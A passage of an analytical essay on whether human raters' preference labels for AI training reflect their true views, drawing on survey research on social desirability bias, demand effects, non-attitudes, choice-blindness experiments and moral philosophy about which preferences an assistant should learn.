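If 60 of 100 raters prefer answer A but 20 of those 60 click B, the bias would be 20 points, more than the average for any topic in the table. A more typical bias of 8 points would reduce the votes for A from 60 to 52, still a majority. But it would reverse a majority of 55 to 45, so a small bias can matter when opinion is closely divided.

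The low averages are also partly due to the weakness of the method. Blair and colleagues calculated that 98 of the 264 experiments were so small that a direct question would probably have come closer to the truth, despite its bias. Only 59 were large enough both to improve on a direct question and to detect a bias reliably. A study with 1,000 people has an 80% chance of detecting a bias only if the bias is more than 16 points. Blair and colleagues acknowledge that they may be mistaking a failure to find bias for its absence, and they conclude more cautiously that average biases of 10 or 15 points can be ruled out on most topics.

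Unpublished work could have shifted the averages too. Many researchers said they had run a list experiment, "not found anything" and dropped it. The direction of any resulting distortion is unclear because some researchers hoped to find a bias and others hoped to find none.

### Answering a screen or a person

Raters have no interviewer in the room. In a 2007 review of survey research on sensitive questions, Roger Tourangeau and Ting Yan reported that people admit to more drug use and other embarrassing behaviour when they fill in a questionnaire themselves than when an interviewer asks the questions. They concluded that misreporting depends largely on the situation, including whether the respondent has anything embarrassing to report.

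More disclosure doesn't necessarily mean more accuracy, since people can exaggerate. In 2008, Frauke Kreuter, Stanley Presser and Tourangeau tested this by checking university graduates' answers against the university's records. They randomly assigned the graduates to a telephone interviewer, a recorded voice or a web form. Graduates using the web form, the closest of the three to a rater's screen, reported the most sensitive information and were the most accurate. Those speaking to an interviewer reported the least and were the least accurate, and those answering the recorded voice fell in between.

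When respondents fill in a form themselves, their answers are hidden from an interviewer, but Blair and colleagues point out that researchers or the authorities can often connect the answers to them later. The form therefore helps respondents who worry about the interviewer much more than those who worry about whoever reads the data afterwards. The only people who see a rater's answers are those who read the data afterwards.

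Blair and colleagues could not separate the effect of the survey method from that of the topic, because researchers tended to study different topics with different methods. Their averages therefore cannot show how much of the bias would disappear if every respondent had answered on a screen.

### A survey checked against a real vote

A list experiment gives only another estimate, so a gap between its result and the direct question's could come from error in the list experiment. *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions* (Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro, 2015) compares survey estimates with the official count from Mississippi's 2011 referendum on an anti-abortion measure, which gives the true result.

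They asked people how they had voted, both directly and by three indirect methods: a list experiment, randomized response, and an endorsement experiment. In randomized response, a chance device such as a coin or a die disguises each person's answer. In an endorsement experiment, the researcher tells respondents that a certain group supports a policy, asks what they think of it, and infers their opinion of the group from how much the endorsement changes support for the policy.

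People substantially underreported voting against the measure when asked directly. All three indirect methods came closer to the official result, and randomized response and the endorsement experiment came closest.

This counts against the view that misreporting is small. The voters had cast secret ballots on a moral question about which Americans openly disagree, yet many of those who had voted no were unwilling to say so. A question about abortion is also much closer to what a rater sees than a question about bribery or dictators. Some of the error could have had other causes. For example, people who had voted no could have been less likely to take part, but that would have affected the indirect methods too.

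There are two reasons not to apply the result directly to raters. First, Rosenfeld and colleagues describe the problem as respondents giving answers they think the interviewer will find more acceptable, and a rater has no interviewer. Second, their respondents had to report how they had voted, while a rater who prefers a frank answer about abortion does not, although she may feel that her choice reveals her vote.

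### Telling people what the researcher wants

Two research teams measured demand effects, in which people answer as they think the researcher would like, by telling participants what the researchers expected.

Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, repeated five published experiments online with more than 12,000 people. In one, participants chose between news stories from outlets such as Fox News and MSNBC, to test whether they would favour an outlet friendly to their own party. Some participants received no explanation, while others learned that the researchers expected people to choose the friendly outlet. In one version, a further group learned that the researchers expected the opposite, and received a plausible reason for it.

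Many participants understood what they were told. In the first news experiment, stating the hypothesis explicitly made people 19 percentage points more likely to identify it afterwards, but no more likely to respond in ways that confirmed it. Across the experiments, people who knew the hypothesis produced much the same results as people who did not.

Mummolo and Peterson then offered some participants an extra 25 cents if their answers supported the hypothesis. On Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, the bonus increased the measured effect by 14 points in an experiment on whether Americans are less willing to attack a democracy. In an experiment on welfare, it increased the effect by 5 points, which was borderline statistically significant. Participants from the survey company Qualtrics did not respond to the bonus. Mummolo and Peterson concluded that most people cannot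 easily produce the result a researcher wants, even when they have a reason to try.

Another possibility is that many participants had stopped reading. A blog post titled *Hey Participants in Survey Experiments Aren't Paying Attention* (2019) attributes this explanation to a researcher named Sood. Mummolo and Peterson's data give it some support, because a sizeable share of participants could not pick out the hypothesis minutes after reading it, and the Qualtrics participants seemed the least attentive. This explanation would make the result less reassuring about raters, because a company that pays for careful labels tries to remove people who do not read the instructions, and those who remain are better able to do what the company wants.

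Their measure also makes the result less relevant to preference labels. They tested whether knowing the hypothesis changed the difference between answers to two versions of a question. If knowing the hypothesis had made everyone 10 points more likely to give the respectable answer to both versions, the difference would have stayed the same and they would have found no effect. A developer would be concerned with the 10-point shift itself.

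De Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, measured shifts in the answers themselves. They ran seven online experiments with about 19,000 people on 11 standard tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger or working at a dull job. The researchers told some participants that they expected people to do more than normal (give more, for instance) and told others that they expected people to do less. If any hints in an ordinary experiment are weaker than these statements, the behaviour of people given no hints must lie between that of the two groups.

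The two groups differed by only about 0.13 standard deviations on average, and in most tasks the difference was not statistically significant. De Quidt and colleagues also tried a stronger message, which began "You will do us a favor if you". With that message, the groups differed by about 0.6 standard deviations, and in one task by more than one standard deviation.

If people are choosing between two answers, opinion would otherwise split evenly, and the strength of their preferences follows a bell curve, then a gap of 0.13 standard deviations is roughly the difference between 47% and 53% choosing A. A gap of 0.6 is roughly the difference between 38% and 62%. So few people change their answer when they learn what somebody expects of them, but many do when they are plainly asked to.

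Later evidence supports the first half of that. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, reviewed the research and concluded that demand effects have limited potential impact and that good design is normally enough to deal with them. But good design in an experiment mostly means keeping participants from working out what the researcher wants, whereas companies that buy labels send raters pages of guidelines telling them what is wanted. The strong message and the 25-cent bonus are therefore probably better comparisons for paid raters than the weak hint.

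### What small averages can hide

The strongest objection to this view is that bias can vary widely between settings, as the last column of the table shows. An average bias of −8 points on vote buying could include a bias of −25 in one country and none in another. A developer collects labels on particular questions from particular people, so the average over many settings may be a poor guide to her own data.

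An average near zero can also result from large biases that cancel out, since different groups consider different opinions respectable. An American Democrat who suspects that an election was stolen from Donald Trump may want to keep that quiet, while a Republican who doubts it may feel pressure to say he believes it. If half of a sample shifts 10 points one way and half the other, the average bias is zero although people in both groups are misreporting. Something like this may have happened in a 1994 American study that Blair and colleagues include among the research on racial prejudice. Its estimates were about −10 points for policy questions and +10 for questions about matters such as interracial dating. If the biases cancelled, misreporting would not change a simple count of votes for A and B, but the labels would still contain less information about what each rater thinks, as Braghieri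 found with students' public answers.

On some subjects, researchers have found large gaps almost everywhere they have looked. *The Social Desirability Atlas*, a review of research on the bias, cites comparisons with official or other independent records in which self-reports of business tax evasion, social security fraud and cheating came to less than half of the true figure. People who confess to these things risk punishment, so all four of Blair and colleagues' conditions apply fairly strongly. A rater who picks the franker of two answers risks much less, so a low-stakes subject such as religious prejudice is probably a better guide to her behaviour.

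Surveys in authoritarian countries have the largest average bias, and Vladimir Putin's approval ratings are the best-known case. Russian polls have put his support above 80%, but people who disapprove may be reluctant to say so to a stranger on the telephone. Timothy Frye, Scott Gehlbach, Kyle Marquardt and Ora John Reuter ran list experiments in Russia in early 2015 and published the results in 2017 as *Is Putin's Popularity Real?* They estimated his support at about 80%, within 10 points of the figure from direct questions, and concluded that most of his popularity was genuine.

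A small overall bias can hide widespread misreporting among people who hold the minority view. If 80% of people really support a leader, only the other 20% could be falsely claiming to support him. A poll showing 88% support would be off by just 8 points, but 8 of every 20 people who did not support him would have said that they did. The same is true of labels. When most raters sincerely prefer the safe answer, the bias in the total must be small, even if a large share of the minority is hiding its opinion. A developer who wants to know what the minority thinks would therefore be badly misled, even if the total is accurate to within 8 points.

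Frye and his co-authors returned to the question in 2023 with list experiments from late 2020 to mid-2022. Taken at face value, the results implied that Putin was 10 to 20 points less popular than the polls suggested. However, placebo experiments, in which the added item was one that people had no reason to hide, also produced figures that were too low. The researchers called this artificial deflation and concluded that Putin's true support was considerably less certain than it had seemed in 2015.

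Respondents can distort a list experiment in the other direction too. Some may choose a number at random to finish sooner. With four items they choose from 0 to 4 and average 2, and with five items they choose from 0 to 5 and average 2.5. The difference of 0.5 makes it look as if half of these careless people hold the sensitive view. If 5% of attentive people hold it and 10% of respondents are careless, the list will show 9.5%, and a researcher could mistake the extra 4.5 points for people honestly admitting the view. Blair and colleagues found that 160 of the 166 experiments they could check passed a standard test for whether adding the sensitive item changed people's answers to the harmless ones. That is encouraging, but researchers may have been reluctant to share the experiments that went wrong.

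List experiments can exaggerate or conceal hidden opinion, so a small gap between a list experiment and a direct question doesn't prove that people were honest. The Mississippi study avoids this problem because it could compare answers with the official count, and it found a substantial bias. Most matters of opinion have no official count, so researchers have to rely on the weaker evidence from comparing lists with direct questions.

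### What to expect of raters

The survey evidence makes it unlikely that many preference labels misstate what raters think. Someone voting on a public leaderboard from home should have almost no reason to misreport, and neither should a paid rater comparing two explanations of photosynthesis. When a paid rater compares answers on a contested subject and nobody has indicated which is better, the research on attitudes suggests a bias between zero and about 10 points, though the case of abortion in Mississippi suggests it could be larger.

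I expect more misreporting when raters believe their pay depends on choosing a particular answer, since a 25-cent bonus was enough to change some people's responses.

None of these experiments studied people comparing answers from an AI system, and rating differs from a survey in ways that could affect misreporting. A survey respondent answers a sensitive question once and gets no feedback, while a rater may make hundreds of similar choices and receive scores or corrections along the way. She may learn from these what her reviewers like. She may also start to ignore her reviewers if she notices that they rarely check her work.

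It is also unclear whether raters think their choices reveal anything about them. The case for honest labels assumes that judging a text is less revealing than describing oneself, which is plausible when the text is judged for grammar or factual accuracy. But a rater who has to choose between two opinions on assisted dying might feel that she is stating her own.

The calculations in this research require every respondent to have a single true answer that she could give if she felt free to. Blair and colleagues say that their model does not cover people who have no particular opinion but answer anyway. Those people have no true answer to compare the label with.

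## The view that raters often have no settled preference to hide

Some psychologists and political scientists doubt that most people have a true answer to many of the questions researchers ask them. Kuran, by contrast, describes a citizen who knows what she wants and decides whether to admit it.

Suppose a rater has never thought about assisted dying and prefers neither answer A nor answer B, but still has to click one. If she clicks B because it looks safer, social pressure has determined the label even though she hasn't hidden a preference. Kuran's integrity term favours neither answer because she has no private preference to stay true to, so even a very small worry about her reputation is enough to decide her choice.

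If raters often have no settled preference, a gap between their private and public answers may not mean they are hiding one. Suppose 30 of 100 raters firmly prefer A and the other 70 have no view. In private, the 70 click at random, so A gets about 65 votes. When a reviewer is watching and B is obviously safer, all 70 click B and A gets 30. A researcher comparing the two results might conclude that 35 raters were concealing their support for A, but the raters who switched had no preference to conceal.

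### Opinions that appear when someone asks

Researchers call an answer from someone with no opinion a non-attitude. The idea goes back to 1964, when the political scientist Philip Converse, in *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics*, examined a study in which interviewers asked the same Americans the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had tossed a coin.

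People's first answers also predicted their third answers just as accurately as their second answers did. If people had been gradually changing their minds, their second answers should have predicted the third ones better. Converse concluded that some people had fixed opinions and nearly everyone else was answering at random. This model almost perfectly fitted the answers to one question, about whether government or private business should run things like housing and electric power, and fitted the others somewhat less well.

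The model implies that only 30 people in 100 have a real opinion on a typical question. If a share s of people have fixed views and the rest toss coins, the share who take the same side twice is s + (1 − s)/2. Setting this equal to 13/20 gives s = 0.3. Of the 70 people with no opinion, about 35 would look consistent after two interviews by luck, and about 17 would after three.

One objection is that the questions were badly written, and some later researchers found that a model of measurement error described the data better. Converse replied by looking at people who had raised a subject themselves elsewhere in the interview, and found that their answers to the same questions were much steadier. This suggests that whether a question measures anything depends partly on who is answering it. A rater who has nursed dying patients may have a firm view on a comparison about which a colleague has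 no opinion.

A constructed preference is one that people form while answering a question, using whatever the question brings to mind. Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) illustrates this with bets that he and Sarah Lichtenstein offered to gamblers in a Las Vegas casino. One bet gave 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips and 1 chance in 12 of losing 24. The other gave 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips and 10 chances in 12 of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average. About half of the gamblers chose the first bet, but 87% of those who did then set a higher selling price on the second.

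People seem to answer inconsistently because naming a price for a gamble makes them think about the amounts of money, while choosing between gambles makes them think about the odds. Neither answer has a better claim to be the gambler's real preference. Economists struggled to eliminate the inconsistency, and finally succeeded in markets that combined repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for it. Paid rating work also involves repetition and feedback, so a rater could form a steady preference on the job.

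### Four sources of a rating

In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi, Dey and colleagues (2026) applied both ideas to AI training data. They argue that developers should find out whether labels record preferences at all before debating how to combine them. They divide ratings into four types. The examples below come from PRISM, a dataset in which people scored AI responses out of 100. In each example, one person scored the same exchange more than once.

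| Type | Where the rating comes from | Example | Cases | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but has to answer | "Hello", answered with a friendly greeting: 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a preference from whatever stands out | A noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
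| Measurement artifact | The rater misunderstands the task or does not read | A reply that only repeated the user's words: 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | The rater has a real attitude, perhaps not fully formed | A reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person: 63 and 85 | 1 | Train on it |

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted only 44 cases, all of which they had picked because the scores differed by at least 15 points. Anyone with a stable preference would have given similar scores and never entered the sample, so these cases do not show that genuine preferences are rare.

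The sorting also depended on the researchers' judgment. They called a rating a non-attitude largely when they could not think of any preference that would explain the scores. On that basis, they classed as non-attitudes all 18 cases involving pleasantries such as greetings and thanks, and seven of the eight involving factual questions, but none of the other 18. Only four of the 44 cases concerned contested values, and the researchers classed three of those as constructed preferences and one as genuine.

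The most striking example, the greeting, comes from the kind of exchange where people have little reason to misreport anything. It is good evidence that people will rate things they don't care about, but much weaker evidence that they have no opinion about assisted dying. Ghafouri and colleagues rely mostly on older research, such as Converse's, for the claim that non-attitudes are common on questions of value.

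### How often raters contradict themselves

To estimate how common inconsistency is, Ghafouri and colleagues looked for pairs of similar items that the same person had rated. They used PRISM and a second dataset, PluriHarms, in which 100 people scored prompts for harmfulness from 0 to 100. They converted each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for prompts with similar meanings. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its two scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the usual difference.

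By this rule, 136 of 683 candidate pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. Both figures probably exaggerate how often people contradicted themselves. Only 44 of the 136 PRISM pairs were exact repeats, with the same prompt, response and model. In the rest, something had changed between the two ratings, even if only a few words.

The problem is more serious in PluriHarms, where the 673 comparisons came from just seven pairs of prompts. The researchers judged that only three of these pairs made the same request in different words. In the other four, one prompt was worse, for example because it asked for a more graphic account of children abusing a cat. A sensible rater should score the worse prompt higher. Going by the definitions in the paper's appendix, raters did so in about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" comparisons.

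A stricter count in the same paper is more useful. It includes ratings more than 30 points apart on prompts with the same meaning, and ratings more than 15 points apart in the wrong direction on prompts with different meanings. There were 78 of these among the 673 comparisons, or 11.6%, which is still a lot. One person scored a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 and a reworded version at 0.

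About a quarter of raters scored the two reactor prompts more than 30 points apart, but only 5% did so for two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs. Ghafouri and colleagues think people were constructing their judgments from surface wording. Many of them may instead not have known what boron does in a reactor. A rater who is firmly against sabotage can still fail to recognise it, and she then lacks knowledge rather than a preference. The first version also scored 15 points higher on average, so the wording shifted many raters in the same direction, and adding more raters would not cancel that out.

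One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that someone else might disagree.

### Consistent raters see more harm

Random inconsistency would do limited damage, because high and low errors would tend to cancel. To find out whether it was random, Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as privacy and self-harm, and calculated a ratio for each rater and theme:

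inconsistency ratio = variance of her ratings within the theme / variance expected in random sets of her ratings

Variance measures how spread out the ratings are. A ratio of 1 means a rater's scores for privacy prompts are no more alike than scores picked at random from everything she rated, and a ratio well below 1 means she rates privacy prompts similarly. The average ratio across raters was below 1, which is some evidence that most of them were applying views of some kind.

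The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts as 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than the less consistent half. This could change which prompts a developer treats as harmful. The researchers repeatedly drew five raters, took a majority vote on whether each prompt scored above 50, and compared the results for all raters with those for each half. They report that removing the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. In the detailed results, they list 17 reversals when only the consistent half voted and 11 when only the inconsistent half did, but they do not explain how these counts produce the percentage.

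The 13-point gap between the two halves made some reversals inevitable, so those reversals are not separate evidence that something is wrong. Removing the "inconsistent raters" also removed half of the sample.

The ratio can mislead because a theme may contain very different prompts. One privacy prompt in PluriHarms asks how a school records students' grades, and another might ask how to find a stranger's home address. Someone who scores these 10 and 90 will look less consistent than someone who scores both at 80, though she has probably read them more carefully. The permissive raters may have been unsure of their values or may have been drawing finer distinctions between prompts.

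It is also unknown whether removing them would improve an AI system. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train a reward model on the filtered ratings, and they describe the effect of doing so as an open question.

### Noise or carelessness

A critic could accept all of these results and still consider the four types unnecessary, since existing versions of the Bradley-Terry model allow for differences between raters and between items, and could treat inconsistency as another kind of noise. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that the types need different treatment. A rating of a greeting may contain no information about values, while a rating that depends on wording contains some as long as the wording stays the same, and a single noise term would merge the two. They add that in ordinary noise models errors go in both directions, whereas the inconsistent raters in PluriHarms were systematically more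 lenient.

The first reply is more convincing than the second. A model with a separate leniency setting for each rater could account for much of a 13-point difference between groups. But a developer could not use those settings to determine whether a rater who chose A three times out of four weakly preferred A or was responding to something irrelevant, such as which answer came first.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue against inattention as an explanation, because the inconsistency persisted among raters who passed attention checks and were consistent on clear-cut items, and it varied with the wording and the type of content. They also found that age, education, politics and other personal characteristics predicted very little of the inconsistency, so a company could not screen out inconsistent raters by asking about these.

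This makes it unlikely that a few careless people are responsible, but it doesn't rule out careless moments. Someone who reads attentively when the subject is serious may drag the slider anywhere when the exchange is "Hello" and "Hi there!". It's hard to tell whether such a rater is inattentive or has no preference, since people have little reason to pay attention to a choice they don't care about.

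### Defending a choice one did not make

If people look up a stored preference when they choose, they should notice when someone attributes the opposite choice to them. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested this on human raters and also ran experiments on AI judges and on reward models trained with corrupted labels.

Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific, a site for paid online studies. Each compared 20 pairs of AI responses from a public Anthropic dataset. After some choices, Wu showed them the chosen response on a new page and asked them to justify the choice in writing. On four of the 20 trials, Wu secretly showed the rejected response instead, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one." Participants failed to detect 91% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four.

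One participant chose an answer that explained why people call Lucifer the morning star. The page then showed her the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, and she praised it as specific and accurate.

Not all participants were fooled so completely. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant wrote that the response shown was not the one they had picked. AI systems then compared each justification with the two responses. In 42 of the 200 cases the justification matched the swapped response, but in 69 it matched the one the participant had originally chosen. Another 71 justifications were too vague to match either ("Good response. I like it"), and in the remaining 18 cases the participant detected the swap. Nine people who never objected during the task described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards.

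Some participants may therefore have noticed and kept quiet. Wu cites earlier research on the effect to reject the idea that they were just going along with the researcher, and adds that a company's data wouldn't record a silent objection anyway. Whether they noticed still matters for preference falsification, because a paid worker who spots a mistake and politely defends the wrong answer is showing something closer to a demand effect than to the absence of a preference.

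A participant who truly missed the swap may still have made her first choice sincerely. She could have preferred one response when she read it and then forgotten its wording, since she had no reason to memorise it. Wu did not ask people to choose again, so the experiment cannot show that they would have chosen differently. It also cannot identify participants who made their first choice to please a reviewer, because they might miss the swap just as easily.

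The experiment does give developers a reason to distrust written explanations. If people can sincerely justify a choice they never made, a rater's plausible explanation for a label is poor evidence that she had that reason, or that preference, when she chose it.

It is unclear how far this applies to contested subjects. In earlier experiments of this kind, researchers reversed participants' stated moral and political attitudes, and participants noticed a third to a half of the changes, compared with 9% in Wu's study. Most people in Wu's study were reading unfamiliar text about subjects that may not have mattered to them. A rater would probably be more likely to notice if the page showed her taking the opposite side on assisted dying.

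### What consistency checks miss

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend testing whether raters give the same answer when an item is repeated later, reworded, or shown with its two responses swapped, and when a different item raises the same value. The cheapest version repeats a small share of the items. In their example, repeating 5% adds $250 to a $5,000 job.

Repeating comparisons is a good way to identify raters who have no settled preference. A rater who clicks at random will match her earlier choice only about half the time, so 20 repeated comparisons would usually be enough to distinguish her from someone with a firm view.

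Consistency tests do not work on a rater who always gives the approved answer. Suppose she privately prefers A on an end-of-life question but clicks B because it is safe. She will click B again if the company repeats the question next month, rewords it or puts B on the left. She will also pick the cautious answer on a later item about another end-of-life decision. She passes every test because the pressure on her is as stable as a sincere preference would be. Ghafouri and colleagues recognise that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will similarly look reliable even if the company meant something else. They conclude that consistency is necessary for a valid label but not sufficient.

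Filtering for consistency can make the labels less accurate. Among 100 hypothetical raters, 20 prefer A and say so, 25 prefer A but always click B, 15 prefer B, and 40 have no view and click at random. A gets 40% of the votes. A consistency check removes the 40 random raters, and A's share falls to 33%, even though 45 of the remaining 60 raters (75%) prefer A. The random votes had moved the result towards an even split, which partly offset the falsified votes.

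This is a reason to be cautious about the 13-point gap in PluriHarms. The consistent raters may have firmer values and see harm that others overlook, or they may be following a norm more firmly. Either would produce consistently high harm ratings. Nobody is likely to criticise a rater for calling a request about self-injury or reactor controls harmful, but she might have to explain a low score, so if she worries about how she looks, she could give high scores every time.

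Braghieri varied who would see students' answers, but nobody did the same with these ratings, so we cannot tell whether the consistent raters were following a norm or had firmer values. If they became more lenient in private, that would point to a norm; otherwise, firmer values would be the better explanation.

Privacy would help less with raters who have no view. Without the pressure to choose B, they would choose according to the wording, the order of the answers or nothing in particular. The developer would still have to decide which of those conditions, if any, produces an answer worth learning from.

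## The view that publicly defensible preferences are the right ones to learn

A developer could train a system on the answers people are willing to give in public. People have some preferences they would not defend to anyone else, and a system that talks to millions of people arguably shouldn't learn those. If so, a gap between what raters privately like and what they click is not always an error in the data.

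Suppose a user asks for a joke about immigrants. One response mocks immigrants as stupid, and the other is a mild joke about visa forms. A rater laughs at the cruel joke and barely smiles at the mild one, but marks the mild one as better. Her label doesn't show which joke she enjoyed more, though it may still be the right label for an assistant to learn from.

### Preferences that arguably should not count

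The economist John Harsanyi argued for ignoring some preferences, though he wanted to respect nearly all of them. As a utilitarian, he thought the right moral rules are those that produce the most benefit for everyone. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour*, he measured benefit by how far people get what they prefer, and held that only a person's own wants can determine what is good for her.

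But Harsanyi relied on a person's true preferences rather than the manifest preferences shown in her behaviour, which may rest on mistakes. Her true preferences are those she would have if she knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with great care and was in a good state of mind for choosing. He then excluded even true preferences if they came from sadism, envy, resentment or malice. He argued that a utilitarian tries to satisfy other people's preferences out of goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help him hurt another out of spite.

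Such preferences exist. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes experimental games in which people accept a loss to make others worse off. But Harsanyi gave no test for recognising such preferences. He mentioned that the philosopher Leonard Nelson had distinguished legitimate from illegitimate interests without a clear criterion, and left the problem for another occasion. A test matters for the joke because a rater who laughs because she despises immigrants has a preference that Harsanyi would exclude, but one who laughs at the timing may not.

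His argument also applies to fewer labels than it might seem, because most contested ratings involve political and moral preferences, which Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, discusses separately from antisocial ones. A rater who wants a frank answer about assisted dying wishes nobody harm, so the reason for excluding malicious preferences does not apply to her.

Harsanyi also didn't think that being public made a preference better. In a later paper, *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, he called a preference spurious if someone pretends to have it because it seems fashionable or sophisticated, even if she eventually convinces herself that she has it. He refused to count these preferences either. A rater who feigns distaste for the cruel joke to look enlightened would fit his description.

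The political theorist Robert Goodin gave further reasons to ignore some preferences in "Laundering Preferences" (1986), later included in his book *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy*. He compared filtering the results of a collective decision with filtering the preferences that go into it. A constitutional right filters results, because it blocks a law however many people want it. An AI developer who filtered results would train on all preferences and then block the model's cruel jokes, while one who filtered inputs would keep preferences for cruel jokes out of the training data. Goodin favored filtering inputs, because he thought that officially counting a degrading preference insults the people it targets even if it doesn't change the decision.

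He looked for reasons that the person herself would accept. The rater may wish she didn't find such jokes funny, just as a smoker may wish he didn't want to smoke. She may also be willing to give up jokes about immigrants if other people give up jokes about her. In either case, ignoring her laughter respects her preferences as a whole.

Another of Goodin's arguments is clever but not very convincing. He suggested that a sadist enjoys kicking a man more than a dog only because society recognises the man's greater dignity, so the sadist's own preference implies that public policy should respect that dignity. But a sadist could want everyone else to respect the man and still want an exception for himself.

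### Choosing for other people

Goodin also thought that people often filter their own preferences when they make decisions together. He cited research on Thai villages, where people gave the community's interests more and more weight in meetings about public works, then voted differently from how they had said they would. He also cited American voters who reward politicians for national prosperity even when their own finances have not improved, although the researchers who found this explained it differently.

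Like Kuran, Goodin started from the fact that one vote almost never decides anything, but he drew a different conclusion. People have no selfish reason to vote a particular way, because the result will be the same regardless, so those who vote do it to take a moral stand. A rater is in a similar position. Clicking on the cruel joke won't get her more cruel jokes, so she may as well click on the response she thinks is right.

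The rater might mark down the cruel joke even if nobody could connect the label to her. In that case, she privately prefers the mild joke, however much she laughed at the cruel one, and she has not falsified her preference.

Elster's argument in *The Market and the Forum* (1986) suggests why a private reaction such as laughter might be the wrong thing to count. Shoppers can please themselves when a purchase affects only them, but citizens also choose for other people, who may object to decisions based on spite or prejudice. Elster therefore thought that politics should be a forum where people argue, rather than a market where they express their wants in private.

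Elster set out an argument, which he associated with the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, that public debate improves people's preferences. People debating the common good cannot defend a policy just by saying that it benefits them, so they have to offer reasons that others might accept. In time they come to hold the preferences they at first only professed. Elster was wary of this step. Someone may change her mind merely to escape the discomfort of saying one thing and thinking another, and he did not regard a preference formed in this way as autonomous. The argument works only if the reasons persuade her. Harsanyi's spurious preferences also begin as pretence and become belief, so whether to count them could likewise depend on whether the person was persuaded by reasons.

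Elster sympathised with this argument but raised several objections. People can sincerely mistake their own interests for the common good, for example by adopting whichever economic theory favours them. Members of a group can also reinforce one another's mistakes, which may do more damage than selfish errors that partly cancel out. He said he would trust a democratic decision more if a minority had voted against it, because unanimity may come from conformity. He was thinking of people who change their real opinions to match the majority, since he assumed that something like a secret ballot would keep people from just pretending to agree.

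Rating work provides little of the debate this argument depends on. The rater has an audience, but she does not hear from an immigrant who finds the cruel joke insulting or from a comedian who would defend it, and she may not have to give a reason for her choice. Worrying about a reviewer could stop her from choosing the joke without giving her any reason to think differently about it. If the reviewer can trace her label, she also lacks the secret ballot that Elster took for granted.

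### Learning the norms of a role

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) applies similar ideas to AI. It argues that developers should align a system with standards appropriate to its role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think RLHF already does something like this. Developers typically ask raters which response is more helpful or less harmful, rather than which one they would enjoy. The labels are then evidence of how well responses meet a standard, just as a dog show judge can score a poodle highly without wanting to own it. They imagine asking users whether they would personally enjoy a system that could generate copyrighted short stories. If most said yes, that would be good evidence of what users enjoy, but poor evidence of what the system should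 do given legal and moral considerations.

The same distinction applies to the joke. If an assistant should learn what raters enjoy, the correct label marks the cruel joke as better, and the assistant should learn to tell more like it. If it should learn how a good assistant behaves, the correct label probably marks the mild one as better because, according to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, a good assistant respects the values of people other than its user. I think the second target is better for a general-purpose assistant, since its jokes will reach people who never agreed to be their subject.

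Answer B on assisted dying might also fit an assistant's role better. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that a good assistant helps someone facing a hard choice to make an informed decision and does not claim to know which option is best. The rater who clicked B because she feared a reviewer may have given the right label for a bad reason. But fear won't always lead her to the right label. If the next user asks what usually happens in the last days of an illness, a good assistant would tell him, and a nervous rater might still choose the evasive reply.

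### A writing aid and an information service

A comic writer using a private writing aid to draft a bigoted character may need the cruel joke, and only she will read the draft at that stage. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think little is lost by letting people use systems aligned with their own goals when those systems do little harm to others.

Harsanyi offers a way to weigh her freedom against other benefits. He thought people value being free from moral standards that regulate every detail of their lives, and he called the value of free choice V. Suppose the best option produces a benefit of W\* and another produces a smaller benefit of W\*\*. A person may still choose the lesser option if

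W\*\* + V ≥ W\*

For example, if the mild joke is worth 10 and the cruel one 8, the writer may choose the cruel one if her freedom to choose is worth at least 2. Nobody can measure these values for a joke, but under the formula, her freedom has limits. If she publishes the joke and it hurts the people it mocks, W\*\* falls, and V may then be too small to make up the difference.

A city council's information service has a different role because it speaks in the council's name, and some of the residents who depend on it are immigrants. Goodin's argument about official insults therefore applies especially strongly. He proposed that legislatures stop members from insulting groups of citizens in debate. He accepted that members could still vote for racist laws and that the ban would be little more than a "polite fiction", but he thought it worth having because symbols and gestures affect people's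 self-respect. By the same reasoning, the council's service should learn to avoid the cruel joke even if most residents would laugh at it.

The model should not learn to avoid everything that raters feel uneasy about approving, though. People use the service to find out facts, so its answers need to be accurate. Some true answers about crime or disease are uncomfortable to endorse, and a nervous rater might prefer less accurate ones.

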